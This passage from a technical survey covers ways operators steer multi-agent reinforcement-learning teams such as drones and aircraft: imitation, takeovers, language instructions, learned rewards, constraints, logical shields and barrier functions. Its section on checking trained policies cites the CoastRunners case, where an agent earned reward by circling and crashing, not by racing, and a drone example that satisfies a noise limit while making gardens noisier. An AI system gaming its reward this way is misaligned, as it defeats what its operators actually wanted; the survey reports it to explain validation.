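Cloning also limits the team to roughly the operator's own skill. *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Mattson and Brown, 2026) lifts this limit by assuming that the team's reward is known and using the cloned policies as a starting point. At every step, each agent has two candidate actions, one from its cloned policy and one from a policy that is still learning from the reward. Three drones would therefore have eight possible combinations of actions. Central critics estimate the return of each combination, and the team usually takes one of the best. Training also pulls each learning policy towards the cloned one, but mainly where the critics rate the cloned actions higher. After training, each agent needs only its learned policy.

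One team member gave human demonstrations for a task in which two agents carry a ball through a narrow corridor without touching the walls. Only 13 of the 24 demonstrations reached the goal. In the table, −200 is the worst possible score and higher is better.

| How training used the demonstrations | Scripted demonstrator | Human demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning alone (R2BC) | −137.5 | −143.4 |
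| Replaying stored demonstrations | −85.9 | −132.9 |
| Copying them, less and less over time | −111.2 | −109.4 |
| IBMARL | −68.9 | −87.7 |

The team slightly outperformed the scripted demonstrator, which scored −71.2. In a lifting task, the team succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 37% for its demonstrator. In a pushing task, it did better than the cloned policies but much worse than the demonstrator.

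This approach has a drawback for an operator who wants to pass on habits as well as skill, because the demonstrations lose influence wherever the reward favours other behaviour. If the operator always steers A around the school but the reward ignores schools, the reward does nothing to preserve that habit. Zhang and colleagues suggest replacing the known reward with one learned from a person's preferences, so that the same person could supply both the demonstrations and the reward.

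### What a takeover reveals

Demonstrations occupy the operator for whole flights. In learning from interventions, the agents act by themselves and the operator takes over only when something goes wrong. A standard method, HG-DAgger, trains the policy to copy what the operator did during these takeovers. The first moments of a takeover are poor examples, because people hesitate and jerk the controls. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) therefore copies only stretches, typically a second long, in which a person supplied every action. It pools takeovers from many robots to train one shared policy. Pooling gives the policy more examples of a task but does not teach the robots to work together.

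A takeover also works like a comparison, since the operator preferred one action to another. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, train on this preference directly. If $a^+$ is the person's action in state $s$ and $a^-$ the agent's, the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

$$L = -\ln \frac{\pi(a^+ \mid s)^{\beta}}{\pi(a^+ \mid s)^{\beta} + \pi(a^- \mid s)^{\beta}}$$

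where $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss reacts to differences in probability. Suppose a drone's policy gives a probability of 0.6 to flying on towards the school and 0.2 to turning away, and the operator makes it turn. With $\beta$ = 1, the fraction is 0.2 / 0.8, or 25%, and the loss is 1.39. Training reduces the loss by making the turn more likely relative to flying on.

The method also predicts where the agent was heading and applies the same preference to the next few predicted states. One takeover can then teach the drone about places near the school that it never reached. Looking further ahead covers more of the risky situations but makes the assumed preferences less reliable, because a turn that is right where the person took over may be wrong 300 metres further on. Cai and colleagues prove a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the person's, and this limit reflects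 the trade-off. In driving and robot-arm simulations, their method needed fewer demonstrations than earlier methods.

Takeovers can be hard to interpret. In *MILE* (2025), a paper on learning from interventions, the person decides whether to step in without seeing the action the robot has chosen, because checking every action would be unrealistic. Letting the robot continue therefore does not mean approving of its next action. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot in three tasks. They tended to step in when progress stalled, and their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. A takeover is therefore better evidence that the operator disliked how things were going than that the operator's own action was ideal. *MILE*, *Q-OIL* and the work by Cai and colleagues all involved a single agent.

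Corrections are more ambiguous with a team than with a single agent. In a team of three agents, A, B and C, an operator who takes over B may be correcting B or making up for a mistake by C. The operator can hardly watch A and C while steering B, so the absence of corrections to them is only weak evidence that they are acting as the operator wants.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Multi-Robot Collaboration from Single-Human Guidance*, tried interventions with a team. In their game of hide-and-seek, up to four seekers chase faster hiders, so the seekers have to cut them off together. One person switched freely between seekers and clicked where the selected one should go, while the other seekers kept following a simple rule of chasing the nearest hider. After 40 minutes of this guidance, the best team of three caught all three hiders in 84.2% of simulated games, compared with 36.4%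 for the simple rule. With real robots, the figures were 16 and 11 out of 20.

Fine-tuning ordinary cloned policies on the corrections brought no improvement. Fine-tuning worked best when the network had first learned to predict the actions of the whole team. Part of the gain in simulation came from training the policy to predict positions several steps ahead, which involved no human guidance. With four seekers and four hiders, this policy won 81% of games, while the simple rule won 49%. Fine-tuning it on the corrections left its success rate at 81%. On the real robots, however, prediction alone was not enough, and three seekers relying on it won only 9 of 20 games against three hiders.

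### Rewarding resemblance to a controller

Demonstrations can also enter training through the reward. Tran, Pham and colleagues took this approach in *An Interactive Conflict Solver for Learning Air Traffic Conflict Resolutions* because controllers often reject automated solutions that do not match their own way of working. Their program displays five aircraft, two of which will come too close. The controller adds a turning point to the route of one of the two and drags it around the map, while the screen continuously updates to show any remaining conflict. One controller solved 500 such scenarios. Tran and colleagues used 400 for training and 100 for testing.

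The learning agent proposes a turning point $N$ and receives a penalty, which can be written in simplified form as

$$P = \lambda_1 C + \lambda_2 \lVert N - N_{\text{controller}} \rVert$$

$C$ is zero if the aircraft keeps a safe distance from all others, and the second term grows with the distance from the controller's turning point. The coefficients are 1,000 and 1.5, so avoiding a conflict comes first, and among safe solutions the one closest to the controller's scores best. A penalty of 100 corresponds to about 10 nautical miles, so a safe turning point 3 miles from the controller's has a penalty of about 30.

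More than 65% of the agent's solutions to the test scenarios had a penalty below 100, which is a generous definition of resemblance. A turning point 4 miles to the left of the original route is only 8 miles from one 4 miles to the right, so a solution could count as similar even if it sent the aircraft around the other side. Tran and colleagues also assumed that the controller used a consistent strategy, and they did not test whether controllers would accept the agent's proposals.

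Later researchers have collected solutions from more controllers and modeled each one individually, but the conflict solver had one agent that turned one aircraft. If each aircraft had its own agent, the reward would also have to reflect which of the two aircraft the controller prefers to turn.

### Choosing a convention with a sentence

Some preferences are easier to put into words than to demonstrate. When agents A and B meet at a corridor, "A goes first" and "B goes first" work equally well, so both earn the same reward for coverage. The agents may learn either rule, or a complicated convention that no operator would guess. An operator can instead make the choice with a sentence, an approach that goes back to *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (Hu and Sadigh, 2023).

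In their method, instructRL, a person gives one instruction before training. At each step, a simple program describes in words what the agent observes and what it could do. A language model reads the description together with the instruction and produces a probability $p_{\text{LLM}}$ for each action. In one version of the method, the agent then chooses the action with the highest sum of two terms:

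$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \left[ Q(h, a') + \lambda \ln p_{\text{LLM}}(a') \right]$$

$Q(h, a')$ is the agent's expected return from action $a'$ after history $h$, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the instruction. The training updates use the same sum to pick the next action.

Suppose the instruction is "A goes first", B expects a return of 5 from either waiting or entering, and the language model gives waiting a probability of 0.9 and entering 0.1. With $\lambda$ = 0.5, the sums are 4.95 for waiting and 3.85 for entering, so B waits. If B expected a return of 7 from entering, the sum for entering would be 5.85 and B would enter despite the instruction. The instruction therefore decides what B does only when the expected returns are equal or close.

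Hu and Sadigh tested instructions in words in a game where one player can see which of five balls are worth a point and calls out numbers to a blindfolded partner. Many codes would work equally well, but agents told to pick the ball whose number the partner calls learned the convention that people would expect. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, different instructions produced teams that were equally strong but played differently. People coordinated better with an agent when they knew its instruction, which suggests that an operator should be able to see what the agents have been told.

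InstructRL keeps the same instruction throughout training, so an operator could not use it to change priorities during operation. It also needs a verbal description of every action, which is difficult to provide for the continuous movements of a robot's joints.

### Comments during training

An operator often notices what is wrong only after watching the team. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *M3HF*, therefore let people comment during training, up to five times in total. Their test task was a version of Overcooked in which three agents make a salad. The right salad earns 200 points and a wrong delivery costs 50. Each round has six steps:

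1. The agents train for 200 iterations of 25 games each, and then training pauses.
2. A person watches recordings of the team and writes a comment, such as that the red chef should be responsible for getting the onion.
3. A language model, GPT-4o, splits the comment into instructions for particular agents and instructions for all of them.
4. The model chooses a reward template and fills in the details. The templates cover distances, actions and the status of objects. For the onion, the red chef's new reward is the negative of its distance to the onion.
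5. The algorithm adds the new term to the agent's existing rewards in a weighted sum and reduces the weights of older terms.
6. After more training, the algorithm checks whether the agents now earn more of the original reward. If so, it raises the weight of the newest term by a fixed amount. If not, it lowers the weight by the same amount, but never below zero.

For example, suppose a comment on drone C starts with a weight of 0.4 and the fixed amount is 0.1. If the original score improves, the weight rises to 0.5. Otherwise, it falls to 0.3.

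Wang and colleagues compared versions of the method in a divided kitchen, where the agents have to pass things across. The full method had an average return of 102.7. The return fell to 68.7 without the adjustment for performance in step 6, and to 45.3 when the researchers turned comments into rewards without first parsing them. With a single round of comments at the start, it was 43.1, so it helped to comment on what the agents were doing.

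In another comparison in the same paper, the full method reached a return of 164.8 on the same task, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. In that comparison, the same learning algorithm without comments reached 27.4, and the best of three hand-written extra rewards reached 94.9. All these results measure success in the game, and most of the comparisons used only three training runs.

To test the effect of poor comments, the researchers wrongly told the agents that they had completed the task and had nothing to improve. The agents then did slightly worse than without comments. This was a mild test, because the comment contained no instruction, and a confident instruction to do the wrong thing could cause more harm. According to a theorem in the paper, in any sequence of comments, the benefits of helpful ones add up over time, while bad ones can cause at most one limited loss. The theorem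 assumes that training converges and that the algorithm measures performance accurately.

Wang and colleagues also used an AI model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to write the comments from the recordings. Its advice was vague, such as to improve coordination, and helped little. The model dates from 2024, and they expected newer ones to do better.

M3HF adjusts each comment's weight based on the original reward, so an operator's request for quieter flights will lose weight if flying quietly reduces coverage somewhat, even if the operator wanted that trade. M3HF is therefore better suited to advice on how to achieve a known goal than to a new goal that the reward leaves out.

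### Translating instructions for robot teams

*The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) argues for having language models write a team's whole reward from a description, as in *RDA*. Its example description is that the robots should work together efficiently without collisions. This doesn't specify how much efficiency to give up for a lower risk of collision, so the model has to choose a number that the operator never stated.

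In *CRAFT* (2025), a language model writes reward functions for teams of robots. For each part of a task, the model receives a description of the surroundings, the goal in words and an example reward function. It then writes reward code for the whole team, split into named components such as lifting and balancing, and a standard multi-agent algorithm trains the robots. Because the first version of the reward may not produce a successful policy, the language model revises it using each component's learning curve.

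In *Prompting Robot Teams with Natural Language* (2025), the operator's words affect the policy's input instead of its reward. A small recurrent network represents the task and tracks its progress. The network's internal state is an input to a policy trained with multi-agent reinforcement learning, much as objective weights are in a preference-conditioned policy. The robots run both networks on board and coordinate without a central computer. The researchers tested the system in simulation and on real robots.

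Figures on how often a language model misunderstands an operator's instructions to a robot team are hard to find. Researchers usually look for these errors indirectly, through the results of training. *CRAFT* revises rewards that do not work, and M3HF lowers the weight of comments that do not help. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* points out that earlier methods left the language model to infer which incentive had caused a failure. The paper's method measures which actions the reward favours and how it credits cooperation, and gives the model these measurements. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses diagrams of how the agents' decisions depend on each other to predict how an intervention will affect the whole team.

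These checks can reveal a reward that trains the team badly but can miss one that trains it well for the wrong goal. If an operator concerned about noise writes "stay away from houses" and the reward code ignores altitude, the learning curves can still look fine. The operator would notice the mistake only by watching the flights or reading the reward code. M3HF makes both easier than most methods do, because its templates are short and training pauses for people to watch.

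An absolute rule, such as the one about corridors, should be kept out of a weighted reward. Wang and colleagues mention earlier work in which language models turn constraints written in words into separate cost signals, so that training can treat the constraints as limits.

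## Limits and rules the agents must keep

The operator may want the drones to average no more than ten minutes over houses per flight. Extra time over houses on one flight can then be offset by less on another. The corridor rule, by contrast, must hold at every step of every flight. Most research on constraints in reinforcement learning deals with averages. Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025), in *HMARL-CBF*, object that limiting averages makes a system safe only statistically, whereas cars and aircraft need their limits to hold at every moment.

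### A budget for the average flight

A Markov game is a model of several agents acting in the same surroundings. A team that shares one reward is a special case. A constrained Markov game adds a cost function $C^i$ and a limit $c^i$ for each agent $i$. The cost function works like a reward function but counts something unwanted. The aim is to find the joint policy with the highest expected return among those that stay within every limit:

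$$\max_{\pi} V_R^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{C^i}^{\pi} \le c^i \ \text{ for every agent } i$$

Here $V_R^{\pi}$ is the expected return, and $V_{C^i}^{\pi}$ is the expected total of agent $i$'s costs over a run. A limit can also apply to the whole team. For example, the three drones might be allowed a combined ten minutes over houses per flight. In the example flight, they spent 36 drone-steps of ten seconds each over houses, or six minutes in total.

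The usual way to train with a limit is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a penalty and adjusts the size of the penalty along the way. A number $\lambda$, the multiplier, sets the price of one unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and updating the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(V_C - c)\big)$$

If the budget $c$ is 10 minutes over houses, the measured average $V_C$ is 14 minutes and the step size $\alpha$ is 0.05, the multiplier, which is the penalty per minute, rises by 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. If the multiplier started at zero and each pylon earns one point, the penalty for five minutes over houses now equals the reward for one pylon. The multiplier rises by another 0.1 if the next batch of flights averages 12 minutes, and falls by 0.1 if it averages 8 minutes.

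The team still learns from a weighted sum, but the operator only has to set a budget in minutes, and training adjusts the weight to keep the team within it. A limit that the team easily meets ends up with a weight of zero, whereas the top goal in a strict priority order always comes first.

*A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control* (2025) traces this line of research to constrained policy optimisation, an algorithm for a single agent. Later researchers extended it to teams of agents with the algorithms MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrange.

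These methods control only the average. If half the flights spend no time over houses and the other half spend 20 minutes there, the average is 10 minutes and the team is within its budget. Discounting loosens the limit further, because time over houses late in a flight counts for less.

In theory, a budget of zero would turn a limit on the average into a rule for every run, because time over houses is never negative and can average zero only if practically every flight avoids houses. In training, however, the multiplier that penalizes this time could then never go down, because the measured time is never below the limit. Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) note in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* that training with multipliers is often unstable in practice even though the theory is sound.

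### Flight routes around climate hotspots

A study of European air traffic shows how close a team of agents can get to a limit of zero. About two-thirds of aviation's warming effect comes from causes other than carbon dioxide, such as condensation trails, and these other effects depend heavily on where and when an aircraft flies. Routes that avoid the worst areas, known as climate hotspots, can crowd aircraft elsewhere and make traffic harder for controllers to manage.

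In *Aircraft Trajectory Planning for Climate Hotspot Avoidance Considering Air Traffic Complexity*, Baneshi, Cerezo Magaña and colleagues (2024) made avoiding climate hotspots the constraint and low traffic complexity the shared goal. Their complexity score rises when two aircraft spend time in the same block of airspace on crossing headings, at different speeds or in different phases of flight. Each aircraft is an agent, and all use the same policy. An agent can move its whole flight up or down by 2,000 feet, or change its speed by 0.03 Mach.

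The researchers took about 6,000 flights from four hours of real traffic in December 2018 and divided them into overlapping groups of 90 to 120. They compared their method with two policies, each designed for only one of the aims. The table shows the change from the original flight plans over 100 test groups.

| Trained for | Hotspot violations | Traffic complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Low complexity only | −33.3% | −46.9% |
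| Avoiding hotspots only | −98.1% | +12.3% |
| Low complexity, with hotspots as a constraint | −84.2% | −49.9% |

The constrained policy achieved most of both aims, but it did not meet its limit of zero violations for every aircraft, because about one violation in six remained. It also reduced complexity slightly more than the policy trained only to reduce complexity. Adding a constraint cannot improve the best achievable result, so this advantage must come from chance or from imperfect training.

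The test was also easier than real conditions. The hotspots were invented and only 1,000 feet high, so a single change of altitude was often enough to clear one. An aircraft received the same penalty for clipping a hotspot as for flying straight through it.

*Network-Level Aircraft Trajectory Optimization for Climate Impact Mitigation using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Baneshi, 2025), a later thesis, kept the constraint but also let aircraft move sideways. It also defines hotspots from estimates of how strongly emissions warm the climate at each place and time. For example, an area might count as a hotspot if its estimate is in the top 5%.

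The thesis includes an alternative without constraints. It first plans each flight for low climate impact and cost, then uses multi-agent reinforcement learning to reduce complexity. With a moderate weight on climate, this method cut climate impact by 21% and complexity by 11%, and raised operating costs by 1%. Planning each flight separately with the same weight cut climate impact by 27% but raised complexity by 24%.

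These figures are for airspace with fixed routes. In *Network-level aircraft trajectory planning via multi-agent deep reinforcement learning* (2025), where aircraft could choose their routes freely, the same group reported up to 80% less climate impact, with 10% fewer potential conflicts than usual. Baneshi attributes the difference to the free choice of routes.

Some researchers combine constraints with masks that remove unsafe actions before the agent chooses. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this approach for up to 45 aircraft flying around thunderstorms. Their method kept aircraft safely separated in over 99% of cases, compared with 82% for the best earlier method, though 99% would still be too low for the corridor rule.

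### From a rule to a shield

To guarantee a rule, developers first have to write it in a form that a computer can check. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use linear temporal logic, which combines simple statements about the present with words about time. Let $\text{in}_A$ stand for "drone A is in the corridor". For drones A and B, the corridor rule is

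$$\Phi = \mathsf{G}\,(\neg\,\text{in}_A \lor \neg\,\text{in}_B)$$

The symbol $\mathsf{G}$ means "always", $\neg$ means "not" and $\lor$ means "or", so the formula requires at least one of the two drones to be outside at every step. With a third drone, each of the two new pairs needs a similar condition. The logic also has $\mathsf{X}$ for "at the next step" and $\mathsf{W}$ for "until". For example, $\neg\,\text{in}_B\ \mathsf{W}\ \text{done}_A$ means that B stays out until A is done, or forever if A never finishes.

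Shields of this kind work for safety rules, where any violation happens at a definite moment and nothing later can undo it. "The drones eventually inspect every pylon" is not a safety rule, because the drones could still inspect any pylon they have missed so far.

A program then compiles the rule into an automaton, a small state machine that checks what is true at each step and tracks the rule's status. The automaton for the corridor rule has two states, "kept" and "broken". It starts in "kept" and moves permanently to "broken" as soon as both drones are in the corridor. The rule with "until" needs a third state to record that A has finished.

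Blocking a forbidden move at the last moment is not always enough. Suppose a gust can push a drone from the square next to the entrance into the corridor, whatever the drone does. If A is already inside and cannot leave in one step, B must not even fly to that square. The shield therefore has to look ahead, which it does with a calculation made before training:

1. Combine every possible state of the world with every state of the automaton.
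2. Discard all combinations in which the rule is broken.
3. Discard every combination from which no joint action is certain to lead to one of those that remain.
4. Repeat the third step until nothing more drops out.

The combinations that remain form the winning region. During training and use, the shield permits only actions that keep the team inside this region. The calculation is based on which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are, so a gust that occurs once in a million steps restricts the drones as much as one that occurs every minute.

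### Rules that no drone can keep alone

A central shield that sees the whole team can permit every safe combination of actions. At the corridor entrance, there are three:

| | B waits | B enters |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | Safe | Safe |
| A enters | Safe | Breaks the rule |

Drones A and B act separately, so each needs its own list of permitted actions, or local mask. If each drone may enter the corridor only when entry is safe whatever the other does, neither ever enters. They keep the rule but never inspect the pylons there. A may enter if B commits to waiting.

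Earlier researchers also tried to split a central shield between agents. According to Adalat and colleagues, one method puts the agents in a fixed order and lets each rely only on guarantees from those before it. The method therefore cannot handle cases where the guarantees depend on each other. For example, two drones flying side by side through a gap may each be able to stay on course only while the other does.

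#### Certifying a set of promises

Adalat and colleagues call each agent's promise a local obligation and a full set of them, one per agent, a contract. Each obligation is itself a formula in temporal logic. A program certifies a contract if it meets two conditions:

- The obligations together imply the rule for the whole team.
- From the start, each agent has a set of permitted actions such that every combination of them keeps all the obligations, now and later.

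The second condition uses the same calculation as a central shield, with a stricter third step. The program has to find a separate mask for each agent, and every combination of actions that the masks allow must be safe. A central shield requires only that one safe joint action exists.

In the simplest contract for the corridor, B must satisfy $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\,\text{in}_B$, meaning it never enters, and A is unconstrained. The two drones are then never inside together, so the first condition holds. A's mask contains both waiting and entering, while B's contains only waiting, and both combinations are safe.

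A more flexible contract lets B enter later. B promises to stay out until A is done, and A promises to stay out once it is done:

$$\varphi_B = \neg\,\text{in}_B\ \mathsf{W}\ \text{done}_A \qquad\quad \varphi_A = \mathsf{G}\,(\neg\,\text{done}_A \lor \mathsf{G}\,\neg\,\text{in}_A)$$

B stays outside the corridor until A finishes, and A stays outside from then on. Together, these two promises imply the corridor rule, and both drones get to use the corridor.

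Promises that rely on each other could be circular, in that A's safety assumes B's and B's assumes A's. Adalat and colleagues avoid this by certifying the whole contract at once, with a proof that goes step by step through time. The agents start in the winning region, and every combination of permitted actions keeps them there, so no agent ever breaks its obligation.

#### Choosing among certified contracts

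Many contracts can guarantee the same rule, and some make the team much more useful than others. It may be better for A to go first if A is closer, for instance. The method therefore builds a library of certified contracts before training and tries them out while the agents learn. Each contract governs a block of five or ten episodes. The algorithm records the team's return and, once it has tried every contract, picks the one with the highest value of

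$$\hat{\mu}_C + \beta \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1 + N)}{N_C}}$$

Here $\hat{\mu}_C$ is the average return under contract $C$, $N_C$ is the number of blocks that used it, and $N$ is the total number of blocks. Older blocks count for less in all three, because the agents keep improving. The second term favours contracts with little recent data, and $\beta$ sets its strength.

Suppose "B waits" averages 0.80 over nine blocks and "A waits" averages 0.75 over two. With $\beta$ = 1, their values are 1.33 and 1.86, so "A waits" gets the next block.

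The algorithm can safely try out contracts because every contract in the library is certified and the team switches only between episodes. For the same reason, an operator could choose the contract instead. An operator who knows that B's battery is low could select "A waits" before a flight. The guarantee would be just as strong, but the agents would fly well only if they had trained under that contract.

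#### Results in six environments

Adalat and colleagues tested 15 variants of learning algorithms in six environments, with three runs of a million steps for each setting. The table shows the rule in each environment, how many contracts the search checked and certified, and, in the last column, whether ordinary local masks, without promises, could enforce the rule.

| Environment | Rule | Checked | Certified | Ordinary masks possible |
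|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on a single track | No train gets deadlocked | 4,097 | 337 | Yes |
| Collecting food together | No failed attempts to load | 4,097 | 390 | Yes |
| Cars in a line | Gaps stay within set bounds | 12,001 | 22 | Yes |
| Routing paths on a grid | Reserved routes stay clear | 4,097 | 81 | No |
| Warehouse robots | Empty robots make way for requested loads | 1,369 | 16 | No |
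| Doors held open by teammates | The runner can always get back out before reaching the goal | 2 | 1 | No |

In the last environment, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, heads for the goal. Ordinary masks must account for the possibility that a teammate steps off a plate, so the safe fallback keeps the runner away from the doors. Under the contract, the two door holders promise to stay on their plates until someone reaches the goal, so the runner can go through.

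In the three environments where ordinary masks were possible, contracts led to higher rewards. The results approached those of a centrally controlled team with a shield. Choosing between contracts added no significant training time, not counting the time needed to build the library.

A certified contract can be safe but earn little. The library for collecting food contained such contracts, so $\beta$ was set to zero to keep the algorithm from returning to them.

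Each team had only two or three learning agents. The search covered only short formulas without "until", so it would not have found the contract that lets B enter after A. The researchers themselves wrote the vocabulary for the promises, including labels such as "makes way for a loaded robot". In a control room, operators would be a natural source for this vocabulary, because they know which right-of-way agreements work in practice.

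#### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee is absolute only within a model of the world. The model must have a finite number of states and include everything that could really happen that would affect whether the agents keep the rule. If the model includes only gusts that move a drone by at most one square, and a real gust moves it by two, the proof no longer applies.

Each agent must also be able to work out its own mask from what it observes. Under the contract with "until", B has to know when A is done. If B is a drone that can sense only nearby agents, it would need a signal from A or would have to keep waiting.

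The guarantee covers safety but not performance. Adalat and colleagues prove that their method can reach the best safe behaviour if some contract in the library permits it, but they don't prove that the algorithm will settle on that contract. The proof also doesn't cover the agents once someone removes the shield. Developers who want to use a policy without a shield have to check the policy itself, which the next section covers.

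### Barrier functions for continuous motion

Real drones do not move in squares, and dividing their positions and speeds into finely spaced states quickly produces too many to check. For continuous motion, researchers often use control barrier functions. A barrier function $b(s)$ is positive or zero when state $s$ is safe and negative when it is not. In a simple form, the agent may choose only actions that satisfy

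$$\dot{b}(s) \ge -k\, b(s)$$

where $\dot{b}$ is the rate at which $b$ changes and $k$ is a positive constant. The closer the agent is to the edge of the safe region, the more slowly it may approach it. At the edge itself $b$ is zero, so the agent can no longer move outwards. A system that starts safe therefore stays safe, a property called forward invariance.

Suppose two drones must stay at least 20 metres apart. Let $b$ be their distance in metres minus 20, and limit their closing speed to $kb$. With $k$ = 0.5 per second, they may close at up to 20 metres per second when they are 60 metres apart, at up to 5 when they are 30 metres apart, and not at all at 20. If the policy wants to close at 12 metres per second from 30 metres away, a safety filter can pick the nearest permitted speed, which is 5. This assumes that a drone can change its speed instantly. If the policy controls acceleration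 instead, the condition must also account for how speed changes.

Ahmad and colleagues build barrier functions into a two-level policy. The upper level learns to cooperate and chooses a manoeuvre for each agent. The lower level carries out the manoeuvre by solving a small optimisation problem at every step, with the barrier conditions as hard limits. Training adjusts the optimisation's other settings.

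In tests of the method in five simulated traffic situations with 15 to 40 cars, between 93% and 99% of cars reached their destinations, depending on the situation and the version of the method. With the best comparison method, the figure was 85% at a roundabout, 75% at a bottleneck and 11% at a tollgate.

Penalizing crashes more heavily in the reward was no substitute for limits the agents must keep. At the bottleneck, the researchers multiplied the comparison methods' safety penalties by five and then by ten. One method's success rate rose from 9% to 58% and then fell to 18%, while another's fell from 75% to 72% and then to 66%.

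The new method comes with a proof, but it still failed in some experiments. The proof assumes that the agents start in a safe state and that the equations describing their motion are correct, whereas the experiments used an approximate model of the cars. Some of the failures may not have been crashes, because a car that got stuck also counted as a failure.

Barrier functions are also less reliable when three or more agents meet. Choi and colleagues explain that the guarantees are generally rigorous only for one constraint at a time, such as the distance between two aircraft. Suppose A approaches B from the left and C approaches from the right. B can avoid A by moving right and C by moving left, so each pair looks safe, but B may have no action that avoids both. Researchers call such a state a leaky corner. Finding all leaky corners without redoing the whole safety calculation is an open problem.

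Choi and colleagues respond with three layers. First, multi-agent reinforcement learning teaches the agents to avoid situations where more than two of them come close together. Second, if several agents do get close, the system picks the pair that most urgently needs to act. Third, a safety filter corrects that pair's actions.

The filter can also hinder learning, because agents that it constantly corrects explore too little. The researchers therefore phase it in during training. In tests with small real drones and in simulations of dense air taxi traffic, the layers significantly reduced conflicts with little loss of efficiency. The layers make leaky corners less likely but do not rule them out.

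### Preferences built into the set of commands

Developers can also enforce some preferences by limiting the commands available to a policy. A policy that can turn aircraft only in steps of ten degrees will never order a turn of seven. The limit holds in every run and doesn't require a penalty or a model of the world.

*Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) uses the command set to reflect how controllers give instructions. Controllers try to issue as few instructions as possible, because each one takes up their own attention, the pilot's attention and time on a shared radio frequency. A controller would say "turn left 30 degrees" once, whereas a typical learned policy issues three ten-degree turns.

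Giving the policy every command a controller can issue would solve this problem, but training would be harder because there are well over 100 commands for each aircraft. Carvell and colleagues instead train one central policy that controls two aircraft with only five commands: turn either aircraft ten degrees left or right, or do nothing. They then convert its output into realistic instructions in two stages.

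The first stage is a penalty during training for acting too often. At each step, the penalty is

$$r_a = \frac{n}{10} - 1 \quad \text{for } n < 10, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

where $n$ is the number of six-second steps since the last command. The penalty starts at −1 and fades over a minute. Before weighting, seven commands in a row cost 11.5 points in total, while seven commands a minute apart cost 38.5. The policy therefore learns to bunch its commands together.

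The second stage, action-stacking, happens when the policy is in use. The program freezes the simulated clock and queries the policy for a command. It then updates the aircraft's assigned heading and queries the policy again, repeating this until the policy selects no action or selects the other aircraft. Seven consecutive orders to turn right by 10 degrees thus become a single order to turn right by 70 degrees.

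For two aircraft following their routes, the policy issued 113 commands per half-hour episode without the penalty, 14.5 with it and 7.2 after stacking. A policy trained with 37 commands, including turns of up to 90 degrees, issued 6.3, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The smaller command set had a clearer advantage when the aircraft also had to avoid each other. In 100 episodes, the aircraft came closer than the required five nautical miles once under the stacked policy and nine times under the policy with 37 commands. But the stacked policy now issued 81 instructions per episode, or almost three a minute for two aircraft. The command set determined the form of the instructions, but their number still depended on the reward, a weighted sum that in this task gave safety a weight of 2 and the penalty for frequent commands a weight of 0.3.

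If each aircraft had its own policy, the aircraft would also have to coordinate to keep the radio frequency clear. An operator could then set a limit for the whole team, such as ten instructions per half hour, and the policies could be trained under that constraint.

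## Checking that a trained policy follows the stated preference

Developers can easily check whether a policy stays within a limit of ten instructions per half hour, because they only have to count. This is verification, which means checking that a policy meets its specification. Determining whether ten is the right limit requires validation, which means checking that the specification matches what the operator wanted.

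A policy can pass verification and still fail validation. Suppose the specification allows the three drones to spend at most 10% of their drone-steps above houses. Over 300 test flights they average 4%, so the policy meets the limit. But the drones have learned to fly low along the garden fences, where the map shows no house. The operator set the limit because of complaints about noise, and the gardens are now noisier than before. More testing against the 10% limit would not reveal this problem.

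*Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) describes a well-known case from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which the agent earned the most reward by circling on the spot, on fire and crashing into other boats, instead of finishing the race. Teams of agents have the same problem. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) notes that rewards rarely capture all safety requirements, so agents that score well may still collide. Validation needs someone who knows what the operator wanted, although software can do most of the verification.

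### Whether the weights control the behaviour

A preference-conditioned policy takes the operator's weights as an input, so the first check is whether those weights affect its behavior as intended. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* shows that the usual scores can fail to reveal that a policy ignores the operator's weights entirely.

Imagine a faulty drone policy that has learned the goals the wrong way round. With a weight of 0.8 on coverage, it flies the quiet flight (coverage 0.6, quiet 0.8). With a weight of 0.8 on quiet, it flies the wide one (coverage 0.9, quiet 0.3). Three common scores would not expose the fault reliably:

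- Hypervolume depends on which outcomes the policy can produce, not on which weights produced them. It is 0.57 here, the same as for a policy that obeyed.
- Expected utility takes the best available outcome for each weight setting, as if the policy had chosen it. For these two settings the average is 0.77. The operator would actually get scores of 0.64 and 0.42, an average of 0.53.
- Cosine similarity measures the angle between the list of weights and the list of returns, with 1 meaning that they point the same way. It would mark down the swapped policy, but it is lenient towards one that never reacts. A policy that always scores 0.7 on both goals gets a similarity of 1 when the weights are equal and never less than 0.71. The angle also has no sign, so it does not show which goal received too much attention.

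The study compared policies in three games. Tetris has one player, Snake has 256 snakes competing for food, and in a battle arena two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. For each game and algorithm, the researchers trained 30 agents, selected the best and ran them with 30 weight settings spread evenly over three goals. The table compares PPO, whose policy did not receive the weights, with MOPPO, a version of PPO for several goals whose policy received them.

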